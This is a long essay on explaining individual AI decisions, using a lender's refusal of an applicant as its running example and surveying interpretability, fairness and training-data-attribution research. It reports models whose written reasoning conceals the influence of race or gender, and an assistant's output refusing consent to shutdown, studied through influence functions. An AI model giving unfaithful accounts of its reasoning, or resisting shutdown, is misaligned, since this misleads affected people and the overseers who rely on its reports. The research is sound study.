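In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) describes what people would lose if they saw one another only as mechanisms. He starts from how much people care about others' attitudes towards them. Someone who treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the second person. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to what he calls the *participant attitude*, which people take towards those with whom they have ordinary human relationships.

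People can also take an *objective attitude*, seeing someone as an object of policy or treatment, to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson thinks this is often appropriate towards a very young child or someone with a severe mental illness. It can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or forgiveness. A person who takes a wholly objective attitude towards someone can talk and even negotiate with them, but can only pretend to reason with them.

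Strawson makes a similar distinction between excuses. "She didn't know" suggests that resentment would be a mistake on this occasion, though she is still responsible in general. "She's only a child" suggests that she is not yet someone to resent at all. If the officer says, "I thought your form was late", the claimant can show her a receipt proving it arrived on time, and she can change her mind and apologise. If she only hands him the account of her brain, she is in effect inviting him to take the objective attitude. He might use it to work out that she approves more claims after lunch, but he would be managing her instead of reasoning with her.

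The brain account need not have this effect. The officer could say, "This shows that I reacted to your surname. I'm sorry, and I've asked a colleague to decide your claim again." She would be using the account to take responsibility for the decision. When she handed the account over in silence, she showed no willingness to discuss the decision or change it if she was wrong.

Greene and Cohen might say that Strawson is only describing a habit that neuroscience will weaken, but Strawson thinks the habit is too deep for a theory about causes to remove. He also thinks people take the objective attitude towards someone when something prevents an ordinary relationship, such as delusions that cut the person off from reality, and not because they have concluded that causes determine that person's behaviour. Discovering that the officer's brain caused her decision would not give the claimant this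 kind of reason to take the objective attitude towards her, since she could still listen to him and reply.

The officer's account of her brain is evasive because she could have given a better answer and stood by it. Ana's network is different because it cannot discuss its estimate of Ana's risk or apologise for it. A description of its circuits therefore does not replace a better answer that the network could have given, and it may be the best available account of how the estimate came about. But people at the lender chose to act on that estimate, and they can discuss the decision with Ana. If they send her only a description of the circuits, they are being evasive in the same way as the officer.

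A language model that decided benefit claims would be a harder case. It could tell the claimant that his form was late, consider his receipt and reverse the refusal, which is most of what he needs from the officer. Morse holds that it makes sense to ask someone to account for an action only if they can act for reasons. If a model cannot, an apology from it would mean little, and the claimant would have to direct his resentment at the people who let it decide.

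## What features and circuits could tell a person about a decision

Suppose Ana was born abroad and suspects that the lender's network marked her down for it. The application form doesn't ask for her birthplace, but the network might have inferred it from other information, such as her previous addresses. The lender is willing to answer her, and its engineers can examine the network, but they can honestly tell her only what they have evidence for.

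### Four claims about one attribute

The engineers might make any of these claims:

- The network represents foreign birth.
- Changing that representation can alter decisions.
- Foreign birth made a difference to Ana's refusal.
- Ana's refusal rested on foreign birth.

A network can represent something without using it. For example, a language model that reads an applicant's letter might represent her British spelling even if the spelling doesn't affect its estimate of her risk.

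A fact about an applicant can also change a decision without being a basis for it. Suppose a language model can read only a limited amount of text, and an applicant's long surname pushes the last line of her application, about her savings, past the limit. She would have been approved with a shorter surname, but the model did not use the surname as a sign of risk. Conversely, a decision can be based on something that made no difference to the outcome. If an applicant's heavy debts and her foreign birth would each have been enough for a refusal, removing either one alone would not change the outcome, even if the network counted both against her.

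| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The network represents foreign birth | Activations differ reliably between applicants born abroad and similar applicants born locally, more than they would in an untrained network | Whether anything depends on the difference |
| Changing the representation can alter decisions | Decisions change when engineers strengthen or weaken it, but not after similar changes to unrelated directions | Whether it has any effect at its ordinary strength |
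| Foreign birth made a difference to Ana's refusal | The outcome of her own application changes when engineers neutralise this attribute and nothing else | Whether the network used it as a sign of risk |
| Ana's refusal rested on foreign birth | A trace of her run from the attribute to the estimate, showing how much it and the other factors contributed | Whether using it was acceptable |

### How researchers find and test a feature

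The simplest method starts with an attribute that researchers already have in mind. They run the network on two sets of applications that match except for that attribute, then average the activations at one layer for each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

direction = average activations (born abroad) − average activations (born locally)

Researchers can then measure how far along this direction an application lies. Suppose applicants born abroad average 5 on this scale, other applicants average 3, and Ana is at 5.4. On this scale, the model's activations for Ana resemble those for applicants born abroad.

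This method finds only what researchers think to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* does not need to be given an attribute. It is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activations from that list. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

error in the rebuilt activations + λ × amount of activity in the list

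The number λ sets how strongly training favours lists with few active items. Each position in the list is a candidate feature. Researchers look at the inputs that activate it most and give it a label, such as "thin credit record".

Both methods can produce convincing results when there is nothing to find. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn of similar mistakes in AI research. They report that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and to say how uncertain it is. Barez and colleagues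 also caution against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network.

Researchers test whether decisions depend on a feature by changing it while the network is running. *Steering* adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations. *Erasing* removes the activations' component along that direction, which would move Ana from 5.4 to zero. This can disrupt the network, because no ordinary applicant is near zero. *Affine editing* instead moves every applicant to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, which is 4 here. Later layers then receive a normal value that no longer separates the groups. If this edit lowered Ana's estimate from 9.1% to 7.7%, and the direction captured only foreign birth, the engineers would have good evidence that foreign birth made a difference to her refusal.

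### Single neurons as units of explanation

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too soon.

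In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. He thinks most apparent mixtures are related uses that grew out of one another. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He treats the 90% as a rough figure because it depends on what counts as one job.

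Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Another model, given a short description of a neuron, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They accept that some neurons combine unrelated things.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron's activations look unrelated because they include both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases the neuron helps the model produce the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they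 sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons can steer a model about as well as directions obtained by training.

If these results also hold for the models that lenders use, engineers could explain a decision using parts of the network itself rather than features of a second network that only approximates it. The explanation could still be long. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

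### How researchers trace a circuit

Researchers can use a feature to identify what information is present at one point in a network. To find out how that information reaches the output, they can use *patching*. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activation of one component from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. For example, engineers could rerun Ana's application but give one unit the activation it had in Ben's run. If the estimate fell from 9.1% to 6.5%, that unit would account for most of the difference between the two applicants' estimates. If it stayed at 9.1%, they would look elsewhere. By repeating this for other units and connections, they could map the route from the length of the credit file to the estimate.

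Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a way to map how a language model produced one particular output. The result is an *attribution graph*, which they build in these steps:

1. Train a replacement for the model's layers of neurons, made of features that people can interpret more easily.
2. Run the text through the replacement, adding a correction wherever it differs from the original, so that the two give exactly the same output.
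3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it affects. The arrow's strength is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two.
4. Remove the features and arrows that contribute little.
5. Strengthen or weaken features in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

In one example, a small model was given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph had a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for that word's first letter, and from there to features that promote "DAG".

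Removing minor features typically makes the graph about ten times smaller while losing 20% of the behaviour it explains, but the graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. More seriously, the replacement may reach the same output in a different way from the original model. Without the corrections, the best replacement for this small model predicted the same next piece of text as the model in only half of the tests. The final check on the original model therefore matters. Ameisen and colleagues report that the effects in that check generally matched their graphs, with some deviations.

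Attribution graphs also leave out part of *attention*, the process that moves information from one part of a text to another. They show what information moved but not why. If a language model had assessed Ana's application, a graph might show that information from her surname reached the decision without explaining why the model used her surname. Different methods can also produce different circuits for the same behaviour.

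### A hiring bias missing from the written reasoning

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen real résumés, changing only the names to suggest a candidate's race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. But interview rates differed by up to 12% when the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from one company's description made little difference.

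Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before deciding. Karvonen and Marks searched this reasoning for keywords and had another model review it, but found no mention of race or gender. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. Its reasoning on these didn't mention race or gender either, and justified the decisions in neutral terms.

If a model reliably gives the same answer to the same résumé, and changing only the name changes the decision, then the name made a difference in that case. We can establish this without looking inside the model, but looking inside can help show what about the name mattered.

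Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender using a separate set of artificial examples, then applied affine editing to them in every layer. They could do this only with open models, whose weights are public. The gaps usually fell below 1% and always below 2.5%. The edit had little effect on most of the models' general abilities, though one Gemma 3 model's score on a broad knowledge test fell 3.7 percentage points. Completely erasing the directions instead left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

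They also tried résumés that signalled race only through a college. Open models favoured candidates linked to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. A college can suggest more than race, but the same edit reduced this gap too, so the models had probably inferred race from the college.

The editing results are good evidence that much of the gap depended on internal representations of race and gender. But they describe interview rates, while a rejected candidate would want to know whether the edit changed the decision on her own résumé. Karvonen and Marks could not try the edit on the 63 résumés because Claude's weights are not public.

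### Checking stated reasons against influences

The models' stated reasons may have been incomplete rather than false, since qualifications could have affected the decisions along with race and gender. *Walk the Talk* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check a model's stated reasons on a single question. A second language model rewrites the question, changing one factor at a time, such as a candidate's age. Researchers then measure how much each change shifts the tested model's answers and how often that model cites the factor in its explanations. The explanations are faithful to the extent that the model more often cites the factors that affect its answers more.

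In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Age, skills and personality often appeared in its explanations, but gender never did. One explanation gave the younger woman's problem-solving skills as the reason for choosing her, and another gave the older woman's experience. Age and skills may have influenced the choices, but they stayed the same, so they cannot explain why the preference reversed.

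Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable check as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that one of Anthropic's newest models is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, the interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to more immediate safety work, including investigating what drove a model's decisions in particular incidents.

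### A mortgage model with equal approval rates

A model can also represent race while treating racial groups equally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with white Americans and the other a name associated with Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Lenders do not normally rely on language models alone to measure credit risk, but they may use them to assess written information.

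Inside the model, the difference between the two groups' average activations grew from layer to layer, then almost disappeared in the final layer. It was only about 1% of the size of the activations. Pairs of names from the same racial group produced a much smaller difference, so the effect was not simply due to the names being different.

Tripathy and Buckmann then steered the activations for 32 approved applications with white-associated names towards those typical of Black-associated names. They multiplied the average difference between the two groups' activations by up to 40 and added it. In some of the middle layers, this turned almost all the approvals into refusals. When they added ten times the much larger difference from a late layer to a middle layer, all 32 became refusals. Steering applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had far less effect, which suggests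 that the direction of the change mattered and not just its size. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, decisions about applicants with Black-associated names were easier to reverse.

These experiments show that changing the representation of race can alter the model's decisions. They do not show that race made a difference to any applicant's actual decision, because the signal is far weaker in an ordinary application than in the experiments. Suppose foreign birth contributes 0.02 percentage points to an applicant's estimate of 7.4% at Ana's lender. Without it, her estimate would be 7.38%, and the lender would still approve her. If engineers made the contribution 40 times as large, or 0.8 points, her estimate would rise to about 8.2% and the lender would refuse her. This would show that the representation can reverse a decision, even though foreign birth made no difference to her actual one.

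Equal approval rates also do not show that race never affected an individual's decision. In 22 of the 1,500 pairs, the model approved only one of the two applications, the one with the white-associated name in 12 pairs and the other in 10. The name changed the decision in each of these pairs, but the differences nearly cancelled out in the averages. To find out whether race was responsible, rather than something else about the names, researchers could try many names from each group on the same application. They could also neutralise the representation of race at its ordinary strength and see whether the decision changed.

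Tripathy and Buckmann also searched four layers with sparse autoencoders and found no feature with a racial meaning. They suggest that the model spreads the information over many features, or that the autoencoders were too small to separate it. An auditor who relied on this search alone might have wrongly told applicants that the model did not represent race.

### Whether a direction works in a new setting

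Engineers would probably find a direction using test applications and then apply it to Ana's. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that this does not always work. They gave two small language models invented university and job applications with names that suggested the applicant's race. For university places, Gemma 2B accepted 62% of applicants with white-associated names and about 50% of those with Black-associated names.

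To find where the model represented race, they searched for a part of its activations that they could copy from one applicant's run into another's to make the model answer as if the second applicant had the first one's name. In the best layers, this worked in about 85% of tests. They call this part a "race subspace" because it combines many directions.

Replacing the race subspace with its average across applicants reduced Gemma's bias by 57% in university admissions and 38% in hiring. Editing the subspace found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring decisions. But when the same kind of university application was formatted as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit made the model reject nearly everyone. When the applicant's race was stated outright, the edit worked no better than averaging all the activations in the layer.

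Karvonen and Marks had more success in applying directions from artificial examples to real résumés. They used larger models and a different method, and it is unclear which difference mattered. Ana could still be falsely reassured. If engineers edited a "foreign birth" direction and her estimate stayed at 9.1%, foreign birth might have made no difference, or the direction might not have captured foreign birth in an application like hers.

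### What the lender could tell Ana

With mechanistic transparency, the engineers would not have to rely on a direction that might fail. They could follow every path through Ana's run.

Features and circuits might show Ana that foreign birth played no part in her estimate. Resubmitting her application with different addresses would not establish this, because the network might use foreign birth in two ways that cancel out, one raising the estimate and the other lowering it. A complete trace would reveal both. If the trace showed that no representation of foreign birth affected her estimate, Ana could drop that objection, but she could not conclude that newcomers do as well as everyone else. Recent arrivals often have short credit files, so a network can put them at a disadvantage without representing foreign birth.

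The engineers might instead find that a mistake had led to Ana's refusal. If she discovered an account missing from her credit file, resubmitting the corrected form would be enough to show whether the omission had caused it. A trace would be more useful if the mistake had happened inside the model. Suppose a lender used a language model to read letters from applicants' banks, and the model represented "thirteen years" as three. Checking the letter would reveal nothing wrong, but engineers could find the wrong number in the model's activations.

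They could also check the reason the lender gave Ana. Suppose the lender told her that her credit file was too short, and the engineers found that neutralising foreign birth would have lowered her estimate to 7.7%, low enough for approval. A six-year file would also have got her approved, so the lender's reason would be true but seriously incomplete. If another lender's network ignored the length of the file and responded only to foreign birth, the same reason would be false.

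If either factor alone would have been enough to take an applicant above 8%, the engineers would need to neutralise both together and trace what each contributed. They could then say that the network used both as signs of risk when it made the estimate.

Now suppose the trace shows that foreign birth played no part, the data were correct, and the estimate rested on Ana's three-year file and the size of her loan, as the lender told her. She would have lost her strongest grounds for complaint, but she still wouldn't know how training led the network to treat short files as risky, or whether the refusal was fair.

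## Whether a mechanistic account of a decision is unique

Suppose the lender asks two teams of engineers how its network arrived at Ana's 9.1%. One team reports a circuit in the early layers that raises the estimate when a thin credit record and heavy borrowing occur together. The other reports a circuit in the late layers that compares Ana with past borrowers who defaulted. Each circuit alone gives nearly the same estimates as the whole network. The lender has two accounts of the same estimate, and neither team has obviously made a mistake.

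### Matching an algorithm to a network

Many researchers use *causal abstraction* as the standard for deciding whether a simple algorithm correctly describes a network's arithmetic. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, under some translation between the two, interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for the field and as protection against "just-so" stories unrelated to how a network works.

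The early-layer team's algorithm has three steps. It decides whether the record is thin, decides whether the borrowing is heavy, and raises the estimate if both are true. The translation specifies which activations stand for each of these answers. To test it, an engineer changes "thin" to "not thin" in the algorithm, and makes the corresponding change in the network by copying those activations from Ben's run. The algorithm passes if the results match for every such change:

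translation of (network after the change) = algorithm after the matching change

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that learned to take two pairs of objects and answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In earlier work, Geiger and others found no groups of units that corresponded to these steps, but the algorithm did fit once they rotated the activations so that each step corresponded to a set of directions instead of units.

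### What happens when any translation is allowed

A rotation is a fairly simple translation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if translations can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof also relies on assumptions they consider reasonable: the possible inputs are countable, no layer loses information about the input, every output is reachable from every layer, and the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

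They also tried this on language models, using a standard exercise, indirect object identification. A sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with "Kristi gave it to", and the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and uses that order to choose one. With a complicated enough translation, the algorithm perfectly matched untrained models of every size, even though their weights were random and they could not do the exercise. Those models had not learned any procedure, so the match must have come from the translation.

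Researchers can avoid this result by allowing only linear translations, such as rotations, but this assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always do so. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a translation on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with other names, the match was poor.

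Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They agree that a network implements every algorithm that matches it under some translation, but they deny that all these matches explain its behaviour well. They think a good explanation helps people predict what a system will do in new cases. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method, the child should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. A contrived translation that fits only the cases already examined does not help people make such predictions.

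They allow that for one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what anyone could demand beyond a causal match. Ana's question concerns one estimate, but she also has an interest in new cases. She may apply again in three years, and she may want to know whether the network would treat other newcomers as it treated her. An account that fitted only the lender's past applications could mislead her about both.

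### Many circuits for one behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports experiments on networks small enough for researchers to check every possible circuit. One network learned "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A procedure could compute this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both methods always give the same answers, through different intermediate steps.

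This network had only two hidden layers of three units each, yet 85 different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The researchers could interpret each circuit as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each could be running. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. The number of explanations was higher in larger networks and lower in networks that had learned several tasks at once.

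Language models have the same problem. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform the exercise with names, penalising each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits answered every test sentence correctly but shared only 4.1% of their connections. After 20 searches, only 11 of the 7,382 connections found in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues still consider such circuits meaningful but think researchers should stop calling any one of them *the* mechanism.

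Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that take two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Changing 12 selected neurons often made a small language model prefer the intermediate answer, "France". In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two groups with no neurons in common were each enough to cause the change. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only modestly preferred the right answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it also holds for lenders' networks, decisions near the cutoff, like Ana's, may have the most rival accounts.

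### Mahale's test of circuits as evidence

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same software would give a regulator the same explanation. The model was GPT-2 small and the task was again the exercise with names. An analyst who searches for a circuit must make several choices, such as how to switch off the parts left out and how to measure whether the remaining parts still work. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment.

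The search covered 15,840 combinations of settings and found a circuit that met the required standard in 7,561 of them. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement. The main technical statement gave the circuit's rough size and the part of the network where it was concentrated. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% of their connections or less, and the statements differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common statement (41%) described a large circuit in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) described a small one in the late layers.

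Mahale also produced statements for a person affected by a decision, with Article 86 of the EU's AI Act in mind. The statements differed in 39.5% of pairs even in the coarsest version, which allowed only two possible statements and so limited the differences to about half of pairs.

| Statements compared | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|
| Main technical statement, all settings | 73.2% |
| Main technical statement, same measure of whether a circuit works | 59.4% |
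| Part of the network only, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
| Part of the network only, random circuits of equal size | 38.2% |
| Coarsest statement to an affected person | 39.5% |

Circuits of equal size therefore agreed more often than random ones, so the searches were finding real structure in the model. Much of the disagreement in the headline figure comes from differences in circuit size. The study covers only one small model and one task. Mahale plans to replicate it on a second model but has not yet done so.

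Different circuits might still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models that were copying sequences of common or rare pieces of text. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare text, but connections found with text of one frequency also helped the models copy text of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99% of their performance. If Ana's two teams had found circuits like these, they would have reported different circuits that carry out the same procedure.

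Mahale replies that the circuits in his study were not interchangeable, because they succeeded on the same sentences barely more often than chance would predict. But about a third of the circuits had only ten connections, and these chose the right name only about half the time. This weakens his argument, because a circuit that can't do the task is hardly a rival explanation of how the model does it. The largest circuits, however, were right about 95% of the time and still made their mistakes on different sentences, so his reply has some merit.

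### Whether better methods would leave one account

Having several accounts of the same decision is sometimes harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that anyone can turn one correct account into another by adding a variable that does nothing. Accounts at different levels of explanation, such as Marr's levels, can also be true together. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* counts two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same aim and simplify in the same way, but cite different algorithms or different places in the network. Even incompatible explanations may be harmless, since physicists have long used two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions.

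Stricter tests could eliminate some of the remaining accounts. Researchers usually check a circuit on a sample of inputs, and it may fail on inputs that are only slightly different. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use software to prove that a circuit stays close to the full network across a continuous range of inputs. On four sets of images, 9.5% to 46.5% of circuits found by sampling met this standard, compared with 100% of those found by proof. Even for these small image models, the proofs took 3 to 50 minutes on average, while sampling took less than a second. Such proofs are not yet practical for the largest models, though a lender's network might be small enough.

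A proof that a circuit is faithful doesn't show that it is the only faithful one. Hadad and colleagues give an example of a tiny network whose output always equals its second input. One component carries the second input directly. Another carries the first input, and a third signals whether the two inputs differ, so together they also determine the second input. The single component and the pair are both faithful circuits, and neither would work with a part removed. A rule that prefers the smallest circuit would select the single component, but this only settles which account to report, because the other two components also feed into the network's output.

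A defender of mechanistic transparency can rightly reply that none of this affects complete knowledge of the weights. Ana's two teams would agree about every number in the network and about what it would do after any change they could specify. They disagree only about how to summarise it. But mechanistic transparency also requires somebody to have correctly identified every feature and circuit. If there is no single correct list, that person would instead have to know which accounts fit and where they differ.

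### Two accounts of Ana's refusal

The two teams' accounts could both be true, and the difference between them could have no practical effect on Ana. Whether the network combined two warning signs or compared her with past defaulters, a six-year file would have got her approved. The lender can confirm this by running the network with that change, without choosing between the circuits. It can do the same for any explanation that covers only how a different application would have changed the outcome.

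The choice matters more when Ana's objection depends on a step inside the network. Suppose one team labels a feature "born abroad" and the other labels it "has lived abroad". Both labels fit Ana and may fit nearly all the lender's past applicants. The teams could test the labels on people who were born abroad but moved to the lender's country as infants, and on people who were born locally but spent years overseas. If the network marks down only the second group, "has lived abroad" is the better label. Geiger and colleagues want explanations to make this kind of prediction about new cases.

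Sometimes no test will distinguish two accounts, or nobody will run one that would. In practice the lender would then choose between them, because it employs the engineers and has the network. It could try many settings and report the circuit that sounds least objectionable, without saying anything false. Ana would have no way of knowing that other defensible settings gave a different answer.

As a safeguard, Mahale proposes that whoever submits an explanation should list all the settings a competent analyst could defend, run them, and report how many lead to the same statement. Even at the loosest tolerance in the study, the most common statement accounted for only 41% of the results, short of the required 80%. A regulator could apply this test without deciding which settings are right. Agreement would make it harder for the lender to pick a convenient account, but it would not prove the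 statement true, since every setting might share a flaw.

The lender could apply a similar rule and tell Ana as fact only what every adequate account supports. It could still tell her that a longer file or a smaller loan would have changed the outcome. If foreign birth had a role in her estimate under some accounts but not others, the lender could not honestly assure her that her birthplace had played no part.

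## Training history and training data as explanations

Even if every engineer agreed on one circuit, the circuit would show only how the lender's network treats short credit files. Finding out how the network came to treat them that way requires looking at its training and the past loans it learned from.

### Triggering and structuring causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguished two kinds of cause. A *triggering cause* is regularly followed by its effect. A *structuring cause* is whatever makes the triggering cause produce that effect. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor. The hardware and programming that make the cursor respond to the mouse are structuring causes.

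Ana's application triggered her refusal. The structuring causes include the training that made the network raise its estimate for short files, and the meeting where somebody proposed 8%. These causes explain why six years of credit history make any difference, but they can't explain why the lender refused Ana rather than Ben, because his application went through the same network under the same rule.

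*Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports a similar objection to Dretske's theory of the mind. Critics complained that he had explained why one type of event produces another, when they wanted an explanation of each particular event. Training history likewise explains how the network treats anyone with a short file, but an explanation of why Ana was refused also has to mention her application.

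Complete knowledge of the weights would not reveal this history. If an engineer had typed in the same weights by hand, every circuit would be the same, but no past loans would have shaped them. The history can matter to Ana if, for example, the network learned to mark down short files because a clerk had wrongly recorded hundreds of repaid loans as defaults. That mistake would give her a strong objection, even though a network trained on accurate records could have identical circuits.

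### Leaving out one past loan

*Training-data attribution* methods estimate how much particular training examples affected a model's output. Many of them start from the *leave-one-out question*: what would the output have been if developers had trained the model without this example? Ana's lender trained its network on 200,000 past loans, so answering the question for each loan by retraining would require training 200,000 more networks.

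Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, avoided retraining by using the *influence function*, an older tool from statistics. It estimates how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly less, and how that shift would change an output. For the removal of one loan, the change in Ana's estimate is roughly

change ≈ (1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

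- n is the number of past loans, and θ stands for all the trained weights.
- z is the loan to remove. L(z, θ) is the *loss* on that loan, a measure of how far the network's estimate was from what happened.
- ∇L(z, θ) lists how fast this loss rises as each weight rises. Training pushes the weights to reduce the loss, so without the loan they would drift the other way.
- H, the *Hessian*, describes how sharply the average loss over all the loans curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the drift in directions that the other loans strongly resist.
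- f(θ) is Ana's estimate, and ∇f(θ) lists how fast it rises as each weight rises. The ᵀ means that we multiply this list item by item with the list of weight shifts and add up the results.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which is its estimate for every applicant, and the lender trains it on 1,000 loans, of which 91 ended in default. Training minimises half the squared difference between θ and each outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. The best θ is the average, 0.091. For a borrower who defaulted, ∇L is 0.091 − 1 = −0.909, while H and ∇f both equal 1. For removing that borrower's loan, the formula gives a change of −0.909/1,000, which takes the estimate from 9.1% to 9.009%. Retraining on the other 999 loans gives 90/999, which is also 9.009%.

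Koh and Liang found a similarly close match for a simple statistical model that reads handwritten digits. Neural networks are harder because the derivation assumes there is one best set of weights and training has reached it. A neural network usually has many good sets of weights, and developers often stop training before the weights settle.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch with real retraining to five sources, three of which caused most of it. Retraining starts from fresh random weights, while the formula starts from the finished ones. Researchers also add a term that makes H easier to invert but holds the new weights close to the old. And if the original training stopped early, retraining partly shows the effect of training for longer. The other two sources, treating a curved relationship as straight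 and solving the equations approximately, mattered much less. Bae and colleagues conclude that the formula gives a good estimate of something else, roughly how the finished network would change if it had to drop one example while keeping its predictions much the same. That can help an auditor find mislabelled records, but it doesn't tell Ana which network the lender would otherwise have had.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One output they studied was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages merely shared words with the output, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the top passage was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads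 with its crew to stay. Influence was usually spread over many passages. Grosse and colleagues expected the method to miss some important events in training, including the formation of complex circuits.

### How reliable attribution is now

More recent methods follow the training process. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, work back through every training step to calculate how an output would change if any one training example were given slightly more or less weight. They hold every random choice in training fixed, so their predictions apply to one particular network. To test the predictions, they removed a random 1% of the data many times, retrained the network each time, and compared the predicted and actual results. The usual score, defined in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the results in the right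 order and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on small language models learning arithmetic from scratch. Over a full training run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew until nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting their growth produced usable numbers but poor predictions. The method worked well over stretches of 100 steps.

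| Test | Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Best earlier methods | 0.25 |
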